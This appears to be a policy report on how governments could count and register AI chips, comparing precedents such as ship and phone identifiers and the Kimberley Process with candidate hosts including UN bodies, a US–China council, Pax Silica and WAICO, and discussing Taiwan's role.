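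Each ship keeps its seven-digit number for life, even when its name, owner and flag change. The last digit is a check against typing errors. In 9074729, multiplying the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 and adding the results gives 139, which ends in the same digit as the ship's number. The check doesn't prevent fraud, and tankers evading sanctions have sailed under the numbers of scrapped ships. Since 2004, ships have also had to carry the number as a permanent marking, which port inspectors can compare with the papers.

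Mobile phones have carried a 15-digit equipment number since the first digital networks of the early 1990s. Today, eight digits identify the model, six are a serial number and one is a check digit. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, oversees the allocation of model codes, and manufacturers assign the serial numbers. Each code covers up to a million phones. Under the same scheme, about 20 codes would provide enough numbers for every chip in Epoch AI's world estimate, and the central office would have very little to administer.

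A network reads a phone's identification number when it connects and can refuse a stolen phone. Almost all mobile phones have a number, including Huawei's, because operators want to know what is on their networks and manufacturers want their phones to work everywhere. Governments added penalties later. In 2002, for example, Britain made it a crime to alter the number. Copying is still a problem, and in 2020 police in the Indian city of Meerut found more than 13,500 phones with the same number.

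The legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for companies, was created in response to the 2008 financial crisis. When the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, regulators struggled to tell which firms were exposed to it, because different databases identified the same company in different ways. The G20 backed a global code in 2011, ISO published the standard in 2012, and in 2014 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, set up a Swiss non-profit to run the system. Accredited organisations in many countries issue the codes. The regulators who oversee the system include the People's Bank of China and several American agencies.

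Rules on financial trading then gave companies a reason to apply. Since January 2018, investment firms in the European Union have been barred from carrying out many trades for companies that don't have a code. More than 2.5 million entities have obtained one, although many let theirs lapse when no rule forces them to renew. The system also asks companies to name their parent companies, with exceptions. A chip registry could immediately use these codes to identify owners and tenants, so it wouldn't need to invent its own way to tell shell companies apart.

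| | Voluntary start | What made it hard to avoid | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship number | 1987 | A treaty, and inspections in port | Warships |
| Phone number for equipment | Early 1990s | Access to mobile networks | The owner's name |
| Company code | 2012 | Access to financial trading | Companies that no rule obliges to have one |

In each scheme, an organisation that businesses already depended on asked them for the number when they needed something. Governments supplied much of the pressure, but most did so through rules they already enforced in ports and markets.

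### Diamonds and the price of consensus

The Kimberley Process also used access to a market to attract members, but governments defined "conflict diamonds" narrowly and then couldn't change the definition. Since 2003 its members have required a government certificate for each parcel of rough diamonds that crosses a border, and they may trade them only with one another. That made membership hard to refuse. The process has about 60 participants, counting the European Union as one, and covers nearly all rough diamond production.

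The certificate is meant to exclude "conflict diamonds", defined as rough diamonds that rebels use to finance wars against legitimate governments. In 2008 Zimbabwe's army killed about 200 people while seizing the Marange diamond fields. The definition did not cover these killings because soldiers are not rebels. Members restricted exports from Marange, then let them resume in 2011. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped create the scheme, left in protest.

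The Kimberley Process, which certifies rough diamonds, makes decisions by consensus, so a member can block measures that would hurt its own exports. Russia, the largest producer by volume, invaded Ukraine in 2022, then joined a few allies in blocking discussion of whether its diamonds were financing the war. The G7 countries eventually restricted Russian diamonds outside the scheme. A meeting in Dubai in November 2025 again failed to agree on a wider definition of conflict diamonds.

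A list of chip models that needed consensus for every addition would be just as easy to freeze. Under ISO's voting rule, one or two governments couldn't block a revision, though they could still decline to use the revised list.

The parcel certificate can also fail to identify a diamond's origin, because traders routinely sort and mix diamonds from different mines. The later certificate may list several possible origins or simply say "mixed". Resellers also split up batches of chips, so a certificate for the original batch wouldn't show where each chip went. But a chip can keep its own number, which a rough diamond usually lacks.

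### Which incentives carry over to chips

A shared chip identifier would have some commercial benefit. It would help buyers avoid counterfeit and stolen chips, and it would be especially useful to lenders. In 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with Nvidia chips as part of the collateral. A lender in that position wants to know that the chips exist, that they are in the borrower's building and that nobody else has lent against them. Lenders and insurers could ask for registry numbers long before a treaty required them, much as shipping relied on Lloyd's records before the IMO adopted its numbers.

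Access is harder to control for chips than for ships or phones. A ship has to enter ports and a phone has to join a network, but a chip in a private data centre can run for years without outside permission. The practical time to require a number is at the sale, when the exporter needs a licence or the importer has to clear customs. Nvidia could also make warranties and software support depend on the chip having a number. None of these measures would cover Huawei chips sold inside China unless Beijing made its own identifier compulsory and agreed to share it.

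Secrecy is a bigger problem for a chip registry than for these schemes. A ship's number is painted on its hull, a phone's equipment number doesn't name the owner, and the company code leads to details that are mostly public. A chip's serial number is harmless by itself, but it becomes sensitive once a registry adds the chip's address and tenant. The IMO could also exempt warships without damaging a scheme for merchant shipping, whereas a chip count has to include military chips.

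Industry could have an identifier and a record format ready while governments are still negotiating, and export licensing could spread them to most chips that cross borders. But chips that stay in their home country, including nearly all those in American and Chinese military sites, would be declared by that country's government, and no one else can require it to declare them.

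## Who could host a common registry, and how could it start?

A government that decided to declare its chips would send the list to a host body. That body would keep the entries, employ the staff and convene the members, so rival governments would care a great deal about who controlled it. Five questions help to compare the candidates: whether the countries that make and own most AI chips would belong, who could block decisions, whether the host could keep secrets, how soon it could start, and who would accept its authority.

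There are seven main candidates. A UN working group could design the registry and hand it to a UN office, or governments could create a new agency modelled on the IAEA. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge. Two groups formed in 2026 could each run a registry for their own members. One is the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, an American-led pact on AI supply chains, and the other is the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a body that would certify how well countries regulate AI. The last candidate is a private non-profit.

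| Host | Are the main makers and owners inside? | Who could block decisions? | Could it keep secrets? | How soon could it start? | Who would accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN group, then a UN office | All except Taiwan | Any state, under consensus | Little experience with secret entries | 2029 to 2031 | Most states, but not the US at present |
| New agency like the IAEA | All except Taiwan, if both powers join | No single state, if it votes as the IAEA's board does | The IAEA has a good record | About four years, at the IAEA's pace | Most states, if both powers agree |
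| US–China council | The two largest owners | The US or China | Only if the two trust its staff | First registers 120 days after the treaty takes effect | The two powers, and others less readily |
| San Francisco Declaration group | Many makers, but not China | Probably the US | Easier among allies | Possibly within a year or two | US allies and partners |
| WAICO | China, but few other makers | Probably China | Untested | Possibly within a year or two | Its members, but probably not the US |
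| Certification body | Depends who joins | Depends on its board | National regulators would keep most details | Agreement on its structure within six months of a summit | States that want the trade |
| Non-profit | Companies anywhere, including Taiwan | Its board | Vulnerable to courts where it is registered | Months, if voluntary | Companies first, governments later |

### Hosts open to every state

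The UN's main advantage is its broad membership. Secretary-General António Guterres said in July 2026 that AI can't be governed by a handful of countries or companies, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Chatham House thinks the UN process can do most to help countries with different rules understand one another's documents. At the Geneva dialogue, Costa Rica suggested agreeing on a minimum by 2027 that would include shared terms and consistent documentation. A definition of an AI chip and a short list of fields for registry records would fit that plan well.

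But Chatham House also says that the process can't impose binding limits on the United States or China. Under consensus rules, either country could block a UN registry before it began. Supporters can reply that the UN has opened voluntary registers before, and that a public form limited to national totals would need neither inspectors nor secret files. This is a good case for letting the UN write the form but a weak one for relying on it to verify the answers.

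A new agency could have its own inspectors. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested a body like the IAEA for advanced AI in 2023. The IAEA's board reserves places for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, whichever they are at the time. A chip agency could do the same for the largest chip owners, so that its board would change as the industry did.

Trager and colleagues doubt that the nuclear model would work for AI. The nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, so they could agree on what the IAEA was for. Their interests in AI are further apart. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, which is slow and politicised. And members with less advanced industries might use an AI agency to learn technical secrets, as some are believed to have done at the IAEA.

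The secrecy problem looks manageable. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear sites, the IAEA persuaded governments to share intelligence by limiting access to a few staff, who signed non-disclosure agreements. Governments could also brief the director general privately. A chip count would reveal much less than the tests of AI models that Trager and colleagues had in mind. But protecting secrets doesn't give the United States and China a common purpose. The two countries might find one in keeping dangerous AI away from smaller states and terrorists, but smaller states would then have reason to see the agency as a way of holding them back.

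### A council of two

In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. New decisions need the consent of both, and either can veto the technical body that keeps the chip register. The council appoints the technical body's head for four years, and its members pay the regular budget.

The council's membership reflects who owns the chips, since the two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, by the UN scientific panel's figures. A council of two could also change the rules quickly, whereas expert groups review the UN arms register only about every three years. If the threshold for declaring a cluster suddenly looked too high, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, and the council would then decide whether to keep the change.

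All other members would have to follow rules they could not vote on. They could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore their recommendations, and any amendment that the United States and China agreed on would take effect for everyone. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have a strong reason to demand seats, since their companies make essential memory and chipmaking machines. The draft lets the council admit new members and invite other countries to its debates. A plain registry would also impose much less on non-members than the full treaty, which would deny them large unsupervised stocks of AI chips.

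The veto is the more serious problem for a registry. Article III of the draft requires the council to approve challenge inspections, with no exception for inspections of a council member's own territory. Negotiators would have to make sure that a country suspected of hiding chips couldn't veto its own inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better default, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Another option is a yearly quota of inspections that neither side can refuse, like the 18 under New START.

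A country that left the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable all its large clusters. Neither power is likely to accept that condition just to exchange lists. A registry would probably need an ordinary exit clause, and each side would have to accept that the other could leave and keep its chips.

### One group led by Washington, another by Beijing

The San Francisco Declaration came out of Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on technology supply chains. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reports that the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed it on 15 November 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reported that Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, where the chip toolmaker ASML is based,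 were expected to follow that week.

The signatories propose five working groups. None is explicitly about counting chips, but the groups on supply chain cooperation and on security could take it up. The signatories also say they will work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

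Pax Silica's planned tracking platform in Panama is further along. Tanner and colleagues write that the State Department expects to fund up to three agreements, worth $1 million to $50 million each. Vetted shipments would clear customs faster, according to Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama*. That gives companies a commercial reason to supply records. The platform would track chips through a port, but it wouldn't by itself show who had them a year later.

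Trager and colleagues explain that such clubs are appealing because fewer countries can agree faster and allies share information more willingly. The drawback is that China is outside. The State Department says Pax Silica isn't meant to isolate any one country, but Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the declaration by opposing closed, exclusive groupings. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* also lists complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, though Bean still considers it the best placed of its kind.

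A club meant to catch smugglers leaves China out intentionally. An agreement between rivals would need China's participation, but the club could still prepare for one, because its members' factory records would provide a check on what both powers declared. China would want to examine those records itself before trusting a total that its rivals had added up.

WAICO's membership has the opposite gap. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include twelve Asian and ten African countries, as well as Brazil and Serbia, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). China's premier had proposed the organisation only a year earlier, so China can move quickly when it leads.

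Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the Global South. Countries with few chips could use it to press for more, and China would probably rather give figures to a body in Shanghai than to one that Washington dominates. By the same reasoning, the United States would not send its serial numbers to Shanghai. Apart from China, none of the WAICO founders named in these reports is a major producer of advanced chips or the machines that make them.

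WAICO wouldn't have to be the only host. If WAICO and Pax Silica used the same format, their lists could be compared by serial number to find any chip that appeared in both. Kazakhstan has signed both the Pax Silica declaration of principles and the WAICO agreement, so joining one group doesn't yet rule out joining the other. A country that has signed both would be a natural place to test a common format.

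### Certificates and non-profits

Trager and colleagues propose enforcing common rules through trade. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that adopted and enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries. To stay certified, a country might have to apply these restrictions itself.

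National regulators would inspect the companies, so most secrets would stay within their own countries. Under one version of the standards, data centres with more than about 1,000 chips would need a licence and would have to account for every chip they bought. The organisation could also track where chips were and who owned them. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring an ownership registry with a unique number for each chip.

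Similar pressure has worked elsewhere. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though it is hard to tell how much this reduced money laundering. Trager and colleagues also think governments could agree on the proposed organisation's structure within six months of a summit. They point to the 1944 convention on civil aviation, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month.

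The threat of losing trade works best on countries that would lose more than their trading partners would. Malaysia would have a strong reason to get certified, but few countries could manage without trading with the United States or China. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could cause the stricter version of their scheme to collapse. They suggest starting with a small group of countries and expanding, which could work well against smuggling. It would not produce a complete count of chips, because their proposal covers only civilian AI and leaves out chips under direct military or intelligence control.

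A private non-profit could start sooner and wouldn't need a treaty. The best-known model is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's domain names. *OHGOOD* proposes a non-profit for chips that companies such as TSMC could deal with directly. Trager and colleagues credit ICANN with running its part of the internet effectively, but note that critics, including governments that want more influence, say it lacks legitimate oversight.

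A non-profit also can't compel anyone to report, and a court in its home country might order it to hand over its files. The global company code suggests a way around the first problem. A non-profit runs it, but national rules give companies a reason to register. A chip registry could divide the work the same way, provided the non-profit held only information its members would accept being leaked.

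Since none of the seven passes every test, governments will probably need more than one host. Nuclear controls are a precedent, since states created the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the American–Soviet arms treaties in separate negotiations over 35 years, as Scher and colleagues point out. For chips, a non-profit or UN group could maintain the format, national governments could keep the detailed entries, and the United States and China could inspect each other under a separate deal.

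### How Taiwan could take part

Any host of the registry will need Taiwan's cooperation, because TSMC's production records would be the best check on other countries' declarations. But Taiwan lost its place at the UN in 1971, when the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing.

The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, without having to treat Taiwan as a member state. The inspectors do much the same work there as elsewhere. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan has said several times that it considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

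Scher and colleagues suggest copying this approach. Taiwan would declare that it considered itself bound by the AI agreement and would accept routine and challenge inspections. For a registry, it would open TSMC's production records and declare the chips in its own data centres.

The nuclear arrangement had an advantage that a chip registry would lack, because neither Washington nor Beijing wanted Taiwan to have a bomb. TSMC's largest customers are American, so China would want TSMC's records partly to check what American companies had bought, and it would have little confidence in records that came through Washington. TSMC could instead report directly to the host, and the inspectors could come from countries that both powers accept. Taiwan would need assurance that inspections wouldn't give China its manufacturing secrets or a map of its most valuable factories.

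The World Trade Organization (WTO) went further and made Taiwan a full member, able to vote and bring disputes. Under WTO rules, any "separate customs territory" that runs its own foreign trade policy can join, whether or not it is a state. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, three weeks after China.

A registry could adapt the WTO's membership rule by admitting any government that controls its own export licences. Beijing might refuse. It accepted Taiwan's membership of the WTO when it badly wanted to join itself, and it would need a comparable reason to join a chip registry, such as access to figures on American data centres. The membership rule should be part of the founding rules, so that Taiwan's participation doesn't depend on invitations. Taiwan was invited to the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer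 from 2009 to 2016, but the invitations stopped in 2017.

Even among US partners, Taiwan has a slightly separate status. It took part in the June 2026 Pax Silica summit without being a signatory, according to Focus Taiwan's *台湾がパックス・シリカ会合に出席* (2026), and endorsed the principles in a joint statement with the United States. It isn't among the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration.

The right arrangement depends on the host. Under a US–China council, the IAEA route might be enough, because hardly anyone else would have a vote either. A certification body could use the WTO formula, since Trager and colleagues propose certifying "jurisdictions". Early talks about a format could take place in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC), which calls its members "economies" and admits Taiwan as Chinese Taipei. The United States, China, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Malaysia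 are also members. APEC has no inspectors and its decisions aren't binding, but that wouldn't matter much for agreeing on a format.

### Starting with national totals

The smallest useful step is for governments to use a common definition and publish how many AI chips they have in sites above an agreed size. A UN group could write the reporting form, collect the answers each year and let countries with no such sites report that they have none. Governments could include military chips in the total without listing them separately.

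Suppose that, according to factory records, sites of that size held 20 million chips worldwide, but members declared only 17 million. The totals would show that 3 million were missing, but not which country had them or whether the cause was smuggling, late paperwork or a government that had lied.

These totals would be useful mainly because a government would have to compile a national list to produce them. It could then improve that list, seal it or later show it to inspectors. A government that invented its total would gain nothing, so this approach depends on countries wanting the information for themselves, as Malaysia clearly does.

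### Recognising each other's registries

Countries that already have lists could agree to accept one another's. Aviation works like this. Trager and colleagues note that China accepts foreign flight crew licences if the issuing country's requirements meet the international minimum. American officials check another country's safety oversight before letting its airlines fly to the United States.

Suppose an American company ships 8,000 chips to a data centre in Malaysia. The American registry marks them as exported and gives the shipment a number. The Malaysian registry then opens an entry under that number for each chip that arrives. If only 7,900 arrive, both governments know within days. The US government could then accept the Malaysian entries as proof of where the chips are, and the data centre would no longer have to answer the same questions from both governments.

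Owners might move their chips to whichever country had the loosest registration requirements, so recognition would need minimum standards and regular audits. A country that failed an audit could lose its recognition until it fixed the problem. A UN group could write the standards and help poorer governments meet them, while members or a certification body could carry out the audits.

This route suits friendly countries. The United States and China wouldn't accept each other's registries based on a paper audit, but each could build a group of countries whose registries used the same fields. If the two powers later reached an agreement, they would have fewer formats to reconcile.

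### From confidence-building to a treaty

In an appendix to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe how the United States and China could work up to the treaty in stages. They call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The two countries would do most of the early work between themselves, so a UN group would have a supporting role.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do about chips | What a UN group could add |
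|---|---|---|
| 1. First steps | Start tracking hardware and publish or exchange limited figures | A common definition and a short form |
| 2. Better communication | Exchange confidential yearly reports on major AI systems, including the hardware and the location and capacity of data centres | A voluntary version for other countries, with a place to file it |
| 3. Commitments and tests | Negotiate limits and test ways to check what chips are computing | Advice from other governments on what they could accept |
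| 4. Full agreement | Submit the register that Article V requires and open sites to inspection | Help with national laws and reporting for countries that have few experts |

Two later stages concern making superintelligence safe and eventually building it, by which time the registry would already be running.

In the second stage, the important one for a registry, the two governments would tell each other the location and computing capacity of their main data centres, without publishing the information or admitting inspectors. Other countries could meanwhile report how many data centres they had above a certain size. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers' reporting form to become the template for everyone else, so a UN group could save time by writing a form in advance that both could use.

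The second stage also calls for secure channels between senior AI officials, but progress so far has been slow. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency system for warning each other of serious AI incidents. It wasn't working by mid-November, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, and senior officials were still mostly contacting each other directly.

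The later a registry starts, the smaller the sites it will have to cover. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a registry designed in 2027 for sites with 10,000 chips would have to cover sites with about 370 by 2030 to catch the same capability. Satellites can't reliably find sites that small. This trend is the best argument against waiting for a perfect host, because even the early stages of a registry would record chips that will later be difficult to find.

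### What the Manchester Compact might add

Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. They are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims, none of which mentions chips: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent expert checks, and public benefit.

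A chip count would fit best under the independent checks, because an expert assessing whether a company has declared all its large training runs needs to know how much computing power it has. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and it could later add a standard for reporting computing capacity.

The G20 includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, so most chip owners and several important suppliers would be represented, but not Taiwan. The G20 has also started a global identifier before, the company code, which had a written standard a year after the G20 backed it and an operator two years after that. At that pace, a chip format that leaders endorsed in Manchester would have a written standard in 2028 and an operator in 2030.

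Burnham will need American and Chinese consent for a compact that covers the whole G20. Few people know what the compact will look like, according to a Politico report summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions described something like a "coalition of the willing". A coalition without the United States and China could still agree on a form and publish its own totals, which would give countries such as Britain and Japan some practice, but it would leave out about nine-tenths of the computing power at the largest known sites.

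Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world couldn't wait until November 2027 to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Before then, Britain could ask G20 governments to privately fill in a one-page form for national totals. Governments that couldn't complete it would at least learn which figures they were missing.
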